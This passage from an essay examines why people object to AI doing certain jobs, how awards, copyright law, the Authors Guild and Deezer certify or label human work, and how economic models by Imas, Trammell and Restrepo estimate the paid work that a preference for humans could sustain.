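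People feared AI in a job more when they saw a wider gap between what the job requires and what AI could offer. Differences between countries followed the same pattern. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for healthcare managers, lists India, Saudi Arabia and the United States among the more fearful countries, especially about judges and doctors, and Japan, China and Turkey among the less fearful. The American list of protected jobs therefore doesn't represent people everywhere. Americans may still be right about any job on it, since a moral objection can be sound even in a country where few people share it.

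Fear is also a less precise measure of principled objection than repugnance. A patient may fear an AI doctor because it could miss her tumour, which is a doubt about performance. And if the gap in traits explains the fear, people should fear a machine less if they come to see it as warm and fair. Some apparently principled objections may therefore rest on a belief about what machines can be.

People feared AI journalists least. Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* suggests that readers can decide what to do with an article, whereas a defendant has little choice about a verdict. Ratings in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) fit this explanation. Participants found relying on AI for spiritual guidance slightly more acceptable (3.03) than letting it make hiring decisions without human review (2.73), even though clergy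 top the American repugnance scores. Someone who asks a chatbot about God can stop at any time, but a rejected job applicant did not choose to be judged by AI, and a parish with an AI priest might not have chosen it either.

### Whether principle holds at any price

People can agree that a machine should never do something even if they haven't considered the consequences of ruling it out. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, measured principled opposition by asking whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether using them is morally unacceptable. The researchers acknowledge that these questions are less suited to measuring opposition that depends on results. Measuring that kind of opposition would require questions that vary how well the weapons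 perform and how many civilians they harm.

In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind doubts that many people have what economists call lexicographic preferences for human work, meaning that no improvement in results could make up for losing the human. People may want a human doctor or judge today, but Susskind thinks a big enough improvement in results would outweigh that preference.

Suppose a county makes 1,000 decisions a year about whether to release defendants before trial, and its judges get 200 of them wrong. A resident prefers human judges and would accept up to 30 extra mistakes a year to keep them. If a program would make 180 mistakes, she keeps the judges, because they make only 20 more. At 170 she doesn't mind either way. At 100 she chooses the program. Her preference for judges is as strong as before, but keeping them would now mean 100 more wrong decisions a year, some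 of which would put innocent people in jail. A resident with a lexicographic preference for human judges would keep them even if the program made no mistakes.

An experiment on this decision suggests that few people are like the second resident. Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson had 9,000 participants choose between humans and algorithms for pretrial release or loan approval, according to Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI*. With performance held constant, participants leaned towards the human by 7.6 percentage points for release and 4.3 for loans. If most people gave humans absolute priority, the preference would have been many times larger. The experiment measured how often participants chose a human, so it doesn't show how many mistakes they would accept to have one.

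Beliefs about performance mattered more. For pretrial release, 56% of participants who already thought algorithms were better at the task chose the algorithm, and 63% of those who thought humans were better chose the human. Some of the 44% who thought algorithms were better but chose the human may have done so on principle, although that particular human may also have looked better in other respects. Even a small premium for human work can be hard to find in real purchases, as it was in the market for computer games.

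The reply to Susskind is that a duty, unlike a strong preference, can't be met by providing something more valuable instead. A man who owes his sister $500 does not settle the debt by giving a stranger $5,000. Likewise, if a court owes defendants the judgment of a fellow human being, it does not meet that duty by using a program, even one that makes fewer mistakes. Susskind accepts this. He says enough progress must eventually override any moral view that puts some weight on results, but cannot override views concerned only with the process. He adds that people who hold these process-only views will find their intuitions tested as the results improve.

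Even if the duty passes the test, another obligation may outweigh it. A court also owes something to the people it jails by mistake, and if human judges make 200 errors and the program makes none, the court can't meet both obligations. A defender of human judges can say that the county should then use the program, but that doing so wrongs the defendants slightly and might call for a later hearing before a person. In practice this defender acts like the first resident, with a number much larger than 30, but thinks the court still owes the defendants something. To insist on human judges whatever the number of errors, someone would have to accept any number of innocent people going to jail, and that position is hard to find attractive.

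Susskind also considers whether people might come to prefer machines. In 1979 the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that a program could produce great music only if it had wandered through the world and felt grief, loneliness and hope. Susskind instead imagines listeners who admire machine music because it draws on more human experience than any one composer could live through. The preference for the inspector without ulterior motives is a more ordinary example, and it already exists.

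### Whether objections fade with use

Most people have never encountered an AI judge or care worker, as Dong and colleagues point out, so their reactions are seldom based on anything one has done. Such reactions to new technologies have faded before. Many people condemned in vitro fertilisation before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, but millions of families have since used it. Genetically modified food is a less encouraging precedent for AI companies, since opposition to it has lasted about three decades. According to *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Oldemburgo de Mello's group analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI attracted moral language at levels comparable to genetically modified organisms and vaccines, with the sharpest rise within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

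Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task than people who hadn't, by 0.16 points on the five-step scale, after accounting for trust and other differences. That is less than a fifth of the gap between travel and mental health. Experience may not be the cause, because the people keenest to hand over a task are also the most likely to have tried it with AI. A convincing test would follow the same people from before a machine takes over a role until well afterwards, in places where people got the machine in random order.

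The strongest objectors use AI less, even when it would help them, so they may never get the experience that could change their minds. But experience does not always make people favour automation. Triple-A baseball players and coaches who had worked with automated strike calls still liked full automation least.

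## How institutions require and certify human work

A patient can see that a person is holding her hand, but someone who reads a novel or streams a song often can't tell whether a person made it, even after finishing it. Economists use the term "credence attribute" for a quality that customers can't check by using the product. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in 1973 with repair services in mind. A driver whose car runs again, for example, still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

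Listeners already struggle to tell AI music from human music. Deezer (2025), a French streaming service, commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025. In a blind test with two AI songs and one by humans, 97% could not tell which was which. If passing meant labelling all three songs correctly, random guessing would have succeeded one time in eight, but only 3% passed, so many listeners must have taken AI songs for human ones.

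### How false labels drive out honest sellers

Suppose buyers would pay $30 for a print they knew a person had painted and $10 for one they knew came from a machine. The human version costs its maker $25 and the machine version costs $1. If every label were true, the painter would earn $5 on each print.

Now suppose that half the prints labelled "human" are false. Buyers know this, but they can't tell which half. On average, a print with that label is worth

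0.5 × $30 + 0.5 × $10 = $20

to them. The painter loses $5 on every print she sells at that price, while the cheat makes $19. As painters give up, the proportion of true labels falls and the price falls with it, until every print labelled "human" comes from a machine and sells for $10. Painters break even only at $25, which buyers will pay only if three quarters of the labels are true. George Akerlof described this kind of spiral in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars.

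The painter loses her living because buyers have become suspicious. If they believed every label, they would still pay her $30. A seal they trusted would restore that price, and she could afford up to $5 a print for it. But the seal would also be worth $20 a print to a cheat who got one, so it has to cost dishonest sellers much more than honest ones. The example assumes that buyers will pay more for human work, which they did not do in the experimental market for computer games.

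### Oscar and Grammy rules

Award organisers handle relatively few entries and offer something entrants badly want, so they can demand information that shoppers can't. For films released in 2026, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits acting awards to credited roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and requires screenplays to be "human-authored". The Academy can ask film-makers how they used AI and what people contributed.

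The rules are much looser for the rest of the film. Under wording the Academy adopted in 2025, quoted by IBC, AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, and voters are to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, point out that this leaves the decision to voters. They also describe films with AI-generated actors as ineligible, but the Academy's announcement excludes only the role. A film starring Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress presented in 2025, could not win an acting award for that role, but the announcement would not stop it from winning for its costumes.

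The Grammys, the main American music awards, apply a separate test in each category. The Recording Academy's *69th Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026) allows only human creators to win and bars works with no human authorship. A recording that contains AI material can enter if the human contribution is "meaningful and more than de minimis", meaning more than trivial, and relevant to the category. If a woman sings a song that a program wrote, she can compete for her performance, but nobody can compete for the songwriting. If she writes a song and a synthetic voice sings it, only her songwriting is eligible. The organisers can demand further information, disqualify an entry and take back an award.

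These rules follow from the purpose of the prizes, since an acting award honours a performer's achievement. The rules are easier to enforce on a film set, where dozens of people watch the actor work, than with a songwriter working alone. Harvey Mason Jr., who runs the Recording Academy, said in 2023 that it would not honour "someone who just prompted AI", according to MyJoyOnline. If that person claims to have written the chorus herself, the Academy may have no evidence beyond her word.

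### Copyright after *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Copyright law withholds a valuable right from work that has no human author, though it does not certify anything to buyers. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, agreed with the Office and held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that the Copyright Act covers only works "authored in the first instance by a human being". On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). It could still take up the question in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether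 AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

The appeals court interpreted a statute and did not consider whether the Constitution also requires a human author. It also did not rule on Thaler's later argument that he himself was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* therefore predicts that the decision will have little practical effect, because applicants can name the person who used the program as the author.

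A second case concerns how much that person must contribute. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image with the AI program Midjourney, and it won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* explains that Allen compares Midjourney to a camera, because the Supreme Court accepted long ago that a photographer can be an author. The Copyright Office replies that the law protects only the expression a human has authored. The court hearing Allen's case had not ruled by July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* appeared.

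Without copyright, anyone may copy and sell the picture. That could be very costly for a film studio that hopes to earn money from a cartoon character for decades, but it matters little to someone who uploads thousands of throwaway songs and hopes for a few plays of each. Copyright also arises without registration, so an author may never have to explain how she worked unless a dispute reaches court. Because copyright protects only human expression, a seller who used a machine has one more reason to hide it.

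### The Authors Guild's logo

The Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, licenses a "Human Authored" logo for use on books. Its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* defines the phrase as text "fully authored by one or more human beings", with an exception for a de minimis (trivial) amount of AI text, such as corrections from a spelling checker. The Grammys apply the de minimis threshold to the human contribution instead, so a song can qualify if its human part is more than trivial. A work that is half human and half machine could meet the Grammys' standard but would fail the Guild's.

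The Authors Guild's terms used to permit "brainstorming" and "outlining" with AI. The Guild deleted both words after authors objected that a detailed outline could supply much of a book's creativity, but its *Human Authored FAQ* still allows both activities if they are merely preparatory and no AI text ends up in the book. A novelist who got her plot from a chatbot could apparently use the logo as long as she wrote the sentences herself. For heavier AI editing, the Guild suggests asking whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim to be a co-author.

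To use the logo, an author signs a licence for each title and promises that the book meets the definition. Since March 2026, writers outside the Authors Guild have been able to join by proving their identity and paying $10 a title. The Guild normally limits each author to ten titles a year and lists them in a public database. It doesn't test manuscripts because it knows of no reliable test, so it relies on the threat of legal action for breach of contract, trademark infringement and fraud.

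In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, the publishing commentator Jane Friedman considers certification meaningless without independent checks. She guesses from conversations with small presses that 25 to 50% of books, especially nonfiction, contain some text that AI wrote or helped to write. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that much of the economy runs on enforceable promises and that few authors would risk hundreds of thousands of dollars in damages.

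The threat works only if a liar is likely enough to get caught. Suppose the logo adds $20 to the price of a book, as the seal did for the print, and a dishonest author sells 1,000 copies. He gains $20,000. If he would owe $300,000 when caught, lying is profitable unless his chance of being caught is above one in 15. A writer who works alone and deletes his chats may think his chance is lower than that. So far, Friedman knows of no study showing that certification raises a book's market value, so there is little to gain by lying. More authors would lie if readers began to pay extra for the logo.

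Some readers ask why human books, rather than AI books, should carry the label. The Guild agrees that labelling AI books would be better, but Congress has not required it. Amazon requires publishers to disclose AI content but does not make the disclosures public. A voluntary scheme has to label human work because sellers won't volunteer information that lowers their prices. However, readers may start to suspect every book without a logo, including those whose authors never heard of the scheme.

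### What Deezer's figures measure

Deezer uses software to look for traces that music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the sound, rather than relying on promises. Since June 2025 it has labelled albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks, and it keeps these tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Users can still search for them, but Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, announced a switch due by the end of 2026 that removes them from search results too. Deezer doesn't count music that people make with some help from AI as fully AI-generated.

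Wendel reports that Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from just over 50,000 in November 2025. These tracks make up more than half of all new music on peak days, compared with 34% in November, but only 1 to 3% of streams. That low share of streams doesn't by itself show that people have heard AI music and don't like it.

The figures can't support that conclusion. Listeners find much of their music through recommendations and playlists, and Deezer removes AI tracks from both. A human band treated the same way would also lose much of its audience. In addition, the first percentage is a share of newly uploaded tracks, while the second is a share of everything people play, old and new. Even without any bias against AI, a day's uploads would get only a tiny share of that day's listening.

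Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically bots playing songs to collect royalties. If AI tracks' 1 to 3% share of all streams includes fraudulent plays, and the same fraud rate still holds, real people playing AI tracks account for as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams. This small audience is mainly evidence that fraudsters upload most of this music for bots to play. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that the company plans to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody has played for months.

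Other evidence suggests that people play AI music when nobody warns them. Deezer's chief executive says that 43% of users who switch from other services have AI tracks in their playlists, according to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*. However, that figure includes users with only one AI song, who may not know they have it. In the Ipsos survey, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music and 45% of streaming users wanted to filter it out. Deezer commissioned that survey and sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits from such answers. A fair test of taste would recommend AI and human songs equally often, show the labels to a random half of listeners, and count how many people skipped each song.

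The schemes differ in how much AI they tolerate and in who does the checking.

| Scheme | AI help allowed | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscars for acting and writing | Human performance or screenplay required; AI allowed elsewhere in the film | Academy, which can request information | Ineligible for that award |
| Grammys | Any amount, if the relevant human part is meaningful | Recording Academy, at its discretion | Disqualification or loss of the award |
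| US copyright | Any amount, but only human expression gets protection | Copyright Office or a court | No protection for the AI part |
| Human Authored logo | Trivial amounts of text, plus preparatory work | Nobody in advance | Damages and loss of the logo |
| Deezer | Anything short of a fully AI-generated track | Detection software | Label and no recommendations |

### Verification as labour infrastructure

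None of these schemes gives a worker a record of her own contribution that she can take from one client to the next. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) argue that governments should treat such records as something workers need to get paid, much as a doctor needs a place on the medical register. They think premium brands and platforms would get the benefits if the records were treated as a luxury label for customers.

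McGurk and Khachaturov predict that AI will make competent writing, design and analysis cheap. They expect people who earned good wages because those skills were scarce to depend more on work that customers value because a human did it. They divide this work into three kinds, which require different evidence. A therapist's client needs to know that a person really paid attention, a buyer of pottery needs to know where the pot came from, and an engineer's client needs to know who is liable if the bridge cracks.

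One proposed standard for work that combines people and AI is called constitutive human presence. A person's work meets it if the buyer's reason for valuing the product depends on that person's judgment, attention, responsibility or authorship. This standard is looser than constitutive value in sport, which doesn't depend on what spectators want.

Under the proposal, a translator who revises an AI draft of a medical leaflet would have a record stating that a program wrote the draft, that she made the final decisions and that she answers for mistakes. The record would confirm her role without logging every keystroke, and she could take it with her if she left the agency. Independent auditors would check any system that scored translators on how human their work seemed. Existing technical standards do only part of this. Content Credentials, for example, attach a tamper-resistant history to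 a digital file, including any use of AI, but can't show whether a person's judgment mattered to the result.

The record is useful for the leaflet because a hospital needs to know who is responsible for a wrong dose. For a novel or a print, it might hurt the person it is meant to help. McGurk and Khachaturov cite an auction study by Mandel and Imas in which even slight AI involvement sharply reduced what people would pay. An illustrator who records that AI suggested a background could therefore lose most of the premium for human work, which a rival keeps by hiding the same help.

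### False accusations and surveillance

Checking the work itself would catch some liars, but it would also wrongly flag some honest authors. Verify My Writing, a rival to the Guild's scheme, runs manuscripts through an AI detector and offers a seal to those that score at least 95 out of 100 for human writing. Suppose 1,000 authors apply to a scheme like this and 50 of them are lying. A detector that catches 90% of the liars and wrongly flags 2% of the honest authors would flag 45 liars and 19 honest authors, so nearly three in ten of those flagged would be innocent. Friedman also worries about malicious accusations, since calling a writer's work AI is already a common insult on social media.

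McGurk and Khachaturov also reject detection as a substitute for records of how people worked. But these records are convincing only if they are hard to fake. A chess arbiter can search a player's pockets during a game that lasts a few hours, whereas a novelist may work at home for three years. Software could log every change to the manuscript, but the novelist could still type out a chatbot's text by hand and add some false starts. Catching this might require a camera on the desk. The proposal rules out continuous monitoring and would refuse certification to any system that tracks workers' emotions. Those limits protect workers, but the lighter record that remains depends largely on someone's signed statement, as the Guild's logo does.

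### Who writes the standard

The people who define human work often compete with those they exclude. Established authors have an interest in a demanding standard, and large publishers can spread its cost over many sales. At the $5 margin in the print example, a publisher must sell 400 copies to recover the cost of a $2,000 inspection, and many first novels never sell that many. The Guild's fee is only $10, but it doesn't include an inspection. McGurk and Khachaturov acknowledge that migrants, care workers and people in informal jobs may be least able to pay for proof, although their work is among the most dependent on human presence. They want those workers to help design the standards, and they want records to be portable so that workers can keep their reputations when they leave a platform.

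Standards are harder to write for work that combines human and AI contributions. The Grammys' practice of judging each contribution separately seems better than applying one standard to the whole work, because the parts people care about vary from work to work. A poetry reader may mind a single borrowed stanza, but few cookbook readers care who compiled the index. Even an accurate human label can leave out what the buyer wants to know. A film star's ghostwritten memoir meets the Guild's definition because a human wrote every word, but a fan who bought it to hear from the star might be as disappointed as Joyce Hatto's admirers were.

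## How much paid work a preference for humans could sustain

A trusted label lets buyers pay extra for human work. How many people could live on that money depends on how much buyers would spend and how many workers it takes to supply them. Nobody has seen an economy in which machines do everything else as well as people, so economists have to rely on models and history.

### Jobs, wages and the labour share

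The labour share, as the economist Loukas Karabarbounis defines it, is the fraction of an economy's income that goes to workers for their labour. It can fall while wages rise. Suppose a country earns $100 billion a year and its workers receive $60 billion. If automation raises the country's income to $1 trillion and total wages to $120 billion, total wages double but the labour share falls from 60% to 12%. Neither figure determines the number of jobs, since the $120 billion could go to everyone or to a few thousand celebrities.

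People might keep some work even if nobody preferred them to machines, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can draft 100 contracts or plan 10 gardens in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or plan one garden. The machine gives up 10 contracts for each garden it plans, while the person gives up only one. So it is efficient for the person to plan gardens, even though the machine plans them ten times faster.

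That gives the person a task, but it may not pay enough to live on. If a machine that costs $2 an hour can make the same garden plan in six minutes, the person can't charge more than 20 cents for it, except to customers who want a human gardener.

### Imas's relational sector

Imas argued in April 2026 that customers like these could support a large part of a rich economy. His argument uses income elasticity, which measures how strongly spending on something responds to income. If a family's income rises by 10% and it spends 15% more on restaurants, its income elasticity for restaurants is 1.5. Anything with an elasticity above one takes up a growing share of the budget as people get richer.

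When automation makes goods cheaper, people's real incomes rise, and they spend a larger share on things with a high income elasticity. Imas expects many of these to be in what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what the customer values. He includes teachers, nurses, childcare workers and clergy as well as artists. His precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. People eat at least as much as before, but they spend a smaller share of their income on food, and the workers moved to other sectors.

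Imas adds a second effect, Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with wages in jobs that have become more productive, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Imas welcomes this, because people then spend a larger share of their money on services that resist automation. His experiments with art prints suggest that people want some things partly because others can't have them, so he also thinks demand for these services is hard to satisfy.

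There is good evidence that people want different things as they get richer. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) studied 39 countries since the Second World War. In its model, rising incomes account for over 73% of the predicted movement of workers between sectors, and changing prices account for the rest. But the main analysis divides the economy only into agriculture, manufacturing and services. Services include banking and software as well as nursing, so the result doesn't show that people spend more on human contact as they get richer.

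Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, used much finer categories and traced the labour in each product back through its suppliers. He found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. This is closer to the evidence Imas needs, though Hubmer's measure includes the labour of warehouse workers and accountants whom customers never meet. A service may also be labour-intensive only because nobody has built a machine to do it.

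The historical evidence in Hubmer's paper is less encouraging for workers. In the 2018 version, Hubmer estimates that growing demand for labour-intensive products offset the replacement of workers by machines until the early 1980s. Equipment prices then began to fall faster, and the US labour share fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007, even as Americans continued to get richer.

Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided it had gone too far, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that "small details and hospitality drive satisfaction", but the details he listed included ceramic cups and better seats as well as handwritten notes. A machine could supply the cups and seats, and extra staff also shorten queues.

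Imas claims that spending and jobs in rich countries will move towards relational work, and that labour will keep a substantial share of income. He doesn't claim that this share will rise or even stay where it is.

### A model in which labour takes almost everything

A stronger result is possible on paper. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, considers human-intrinsic goods, which by definition include human labour. A concert by human musicians is one. He supposes that people's wellbeing, u, depends on the quantity of goods that machines provide, K, and the quantity of human services, L:

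u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here e is about 2.718. However much people consume, machine goods add at most 10 to their wellbeing and human services at most 1. The preference for human services is therefore mild, and people could live well without them.

Sensible shoppers adjust their purchases until the last dollar they spend on each thing brings the same benefit. Prices are therefore proportional to marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine goods and e^(−L) for human services. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives total spending. If L stays at 1 because the number of workers doesn't grow, then

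labour share = e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + 10K·e^(−K))

At K = 1, people spend 0.37 on human services and 3.68 on machine goods, so labour's share is 9%. At K = 5, spending on machine goods has fallen to 0.34, and labour's share is 52%. At K = 10, labour's share is 99%, and one unit of human work buys about 810 units of machine goods, compared with a tenth of a unit at K = 1. Once machine goods are plentiful, doubling their quantity cuts their price by more than half, so people spend less on them in total.

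Human services are also a luxury in this model. When K is 5 and most people have an average budget, a person with less than 38% of that budget buys no human services. The average person spends about half their budget on them, and the share approaches five sixths for the very rich. Trammell says standard growth models miss this possibility, partly because they assume budget shares don't change as people get richer.

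### Scarcity, time and new products

Trammell nevertheless thinks the labour share will probably fall towards zero. One reason is that other things will be scarce besides human labour, including natural beaches, minerals, historical artefacts and patented products. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of US GDP, while all the wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%.

Some machine services could stay valuable even when plentiful, because people use them to compete. If two companies in a lawsuit both double their spending on AI lawyers, they may gain no advantage over each other, but neither can safely cut back. Military equipment and cybersecurity can work the same way. People may also want unlimited amounts of something machines provide, such as extra years of life. Labour's share of income can approach zero if just one such product comes to dominate the economy.

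Time is a further limit. People already spend far more in total on films than on live theatre, and Trammell expects much better machine entertainment to draw them away from both. He changes the formula so that L is the fraction of a person's time spent on a human service and N is the quality of machine goods:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Time spent on the human service is worth 1, and the same amount of time spent on machine goods is worth N(1 − e^(−K)). Once time with machine goods is worth more than 1, people spend no time on human services, even if they are free.

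This all-or-nothing result depends on treating every hour as equally good. If people tire of even excellent machine entertainment, they will divide their time. Machine and human company may also meet different needs, as seemed true of the students who felt less lonely after texting a person but not after texting a chatbot. The argument works better for taxi rides, where most passengers mainly want to arrive. It applies less directly to a handmade bowl, because eating from it takes no more time than eating from a factory-made one. Trammell replies that human-made things also take up limited room in the house.

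His most important objection is that inventors keep creating new things to buy. In the original model, machine goods can never add more than 10 to wellbeing. Trammell replaces that fixed limit with N, which rises as research produces new products:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Shoppers can't change N, so the marginal utility of machine goods is e^(−K/N). If N grows in step with K, this is always e^(−1), the same as for human services when L is 1. Machine goods therefore don't lose value as K grows, and labour's share is 1/(1 + K).

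The result depends heavily on the pace of invention. The last column of this table shows the result if N grows only as the square root of K.

| Machine goods (K) | Labour share, no new products | Labour share, N = K | Labour share, N = √K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 52% | 17% | 41% |
| 10 | 99% | 9% | 46% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1% | 99% |

The starting percentages differ because Trammell's second formula drops the factor of 10, so only the direction of change is comparable. With slower invention, labour's share falls to about 40% and then recovers almost completely. Trammell's pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if inventors, or AI doing their work, keep finding valuable new uses for machines about as fast as the number of machines grows.

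He thinks history supports this. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that singers would eventually earn nearly all income, because people would have enough horses, cheese and yurts but would still want songs. Singers now earn almost none of it, mostly because people invented cars, smartphones and other things that no number of horses could replace. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, although no competitor could sell exactly the same thing.

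People also invent new human services, such as personal training and live-streamed gaming. Trammell accepts this but replies that these services can never go beyond what a human can do, while machines have far fewer limits. This reply is plausible for entertainment but less convincing for friendship or care, where customers may not want anything beyond what a human can do.

### Rich people now and rich societies later

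Imas replies that his question is where spending and jobs will go as AI makes goods cheap, while Trammell's is about labour's share of all income in the very long run. He adds that even billionaires, who can buy any machine-made product, spend a great deal on handmade clothes, art and carefully prepared food. He argues that artisans lost work during industrialisation because most households were poor and so chose cheap factory-made clothes. He thinks demand for tailors may return once everyone can easily afford those clothes.

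In a comment beneath Imas's essay, Trammell objects to using today's rich as a guide to future spending, because someone with a billionaire's wealth in 2126 will choose from products that don't exist yet. He compares this approach to studying someone in medieval England who had 40 times the average income to predict how an American on $40,000 would spend money today. The medieval person probably paid servants and musicians for what the American gets from a washing machine and a music subscription.

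Trammell is right that the spending of the rich can't show how future inventions will change demand. But his historical evidence is mostly about performers, and Imas's category is much wider. It includes health care and education, which have taken a growing share of spending in rich countries even as new products multiplied. Neither history settles how much paid work a preference for humans could sustain. Schools and hospitals have so far needed people to do work that no machine could do, so their growth doesn't show how many patients and parents would still pay for a person if a machine were as good.

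In his EIG essay on the human touch, the economist Adam Ozimek looks for an answer in jobs that machines could already do. His examples include pianists, waiters, the 67,500 travel agents who still work in the United States despite online booking, and the 3.2 million cashiers who work alongside self-checkout machines. These jobs have survived, but the number of travel agents has fallen by roughly half since 2000. Cashiers also check ages and discourage theft, so shops have reasons to employ them even if customers don't prefer dealing with a human.

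Ozimek himself accepts that lower prices or better quality can outweigh the preference for a human, as they did for cinema musicians and most furniture makers. His cases are good evidence that automation seldom eliminates an occupation quickly, but weaker evidence of how much work would stay with humans because people prefer a human to do it.

### Work after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens if computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. The economy can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of supplementary work, which he suggests might include hospitality, crafts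 and even judging court cases.

In his model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. Comparative advantage doesn't leave any of it to people alone, because the fixed number of workers would then limit everything else. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because using computers for it would cost more than the work is worth.

In either case, a worker can't earn more than it would cost to replace her with computing power, just as the gardener couldn't charge more than 20 cents. Total output keeps growing with computing power while wages stay below that limit, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, the work of the world's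 eight billion people would be worth more than that of all its computers until computing capacity had grown at least 80,000-fold.

Workers as a group still earn more in this model than they would have without AI, because they could otherwise set up an AI-free zone and carry on as before. But the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. They doubt that workers would necessarily gain from moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one.

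Restrepo asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the world's best, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. He thinks enough computing power can make up for any lack of a human touch, so a preference for humans only raises the amount of computing power needed to replace them.

That may be true of some therapy patients, but Thompson and colleagues point out that it isn't true of athletes. They add that this exception needn't preserve the labour share, since an economy can keep growing without more sport as long as the value of an extra match stays limited.

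Labour could keep its share of income if people spent proportionally more on human services as they got richer. Restrepo's model rules this out by assuming that doubling every input doubles the value people get from the economy, so spending can't shift towards luxuries. Thompson and colleagues object that long-run evidence, including the study by Comin and his co-authors, shows that spending does shift as incomes rise. Restrepo's model therefore doesn't refute Imas, whose argument relies on that shift.

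What people can earn from this work therefore depends largely on whether customers would accept a good enough machine instead. If they would, the machine's cost limits what the human can earn, and wages grow more slowly than the economy. If they wouldn't, the price of human work can rise with customers' incomes. In the experimental market for computer games, buyers paid no more for a human designer, but none of those games was made entirely by people.

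*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models how labour income changes as human work shrinks and productivity rises. Near full automation in the model, labour income is proportional to the product of two terms, one for the human work that remains and one for the productivity of the rest of the economy. If the first halves while the second doubles, workers earn the same total as before. A lasting preference for humans would help sustain labour income by keeping the first term above zero.

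### A few stars or many carers

A large labour share wouldn't guarantee that most workers did well. Trammell points out that a few top entertainers could keep that share high while everyone else's wages dwindled as a share of GDP. A singer who streams a concert to ten million people at $5 each brings in $50 million in an evening. A carer who washes and feeds five people a day can't serve millions, however much her clients prefer her to a machine. Meeting the demand for human carers therefore takes many workers, whereas the demand for human singers can make a few people very rich.

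Imas's hopes for employment rest mainly on work like the carer's. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, close to a third of all workers. Many of their tasks, such as changing beds and marking tests, have little to do with human contact. Nobody has measured the share of hours for which customers would insist on a person, but if it were only a third, that would amount to about 17 million of today's jobs.

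Pay could also fall if people who lost office jobs all moved into care. In Trammell's first model, with K = 5, labour's share is 52% when L is 1. If three times as many people supply human services, so that L is 3, the share drops to 31% and each worker's pay falls by 86% relative to the price of machine goods, because customers pay less for each worker's services when more of their demand is already met. Even with a shortage of staff, Japanese care workers earned little more than the minimum wage in 2017.

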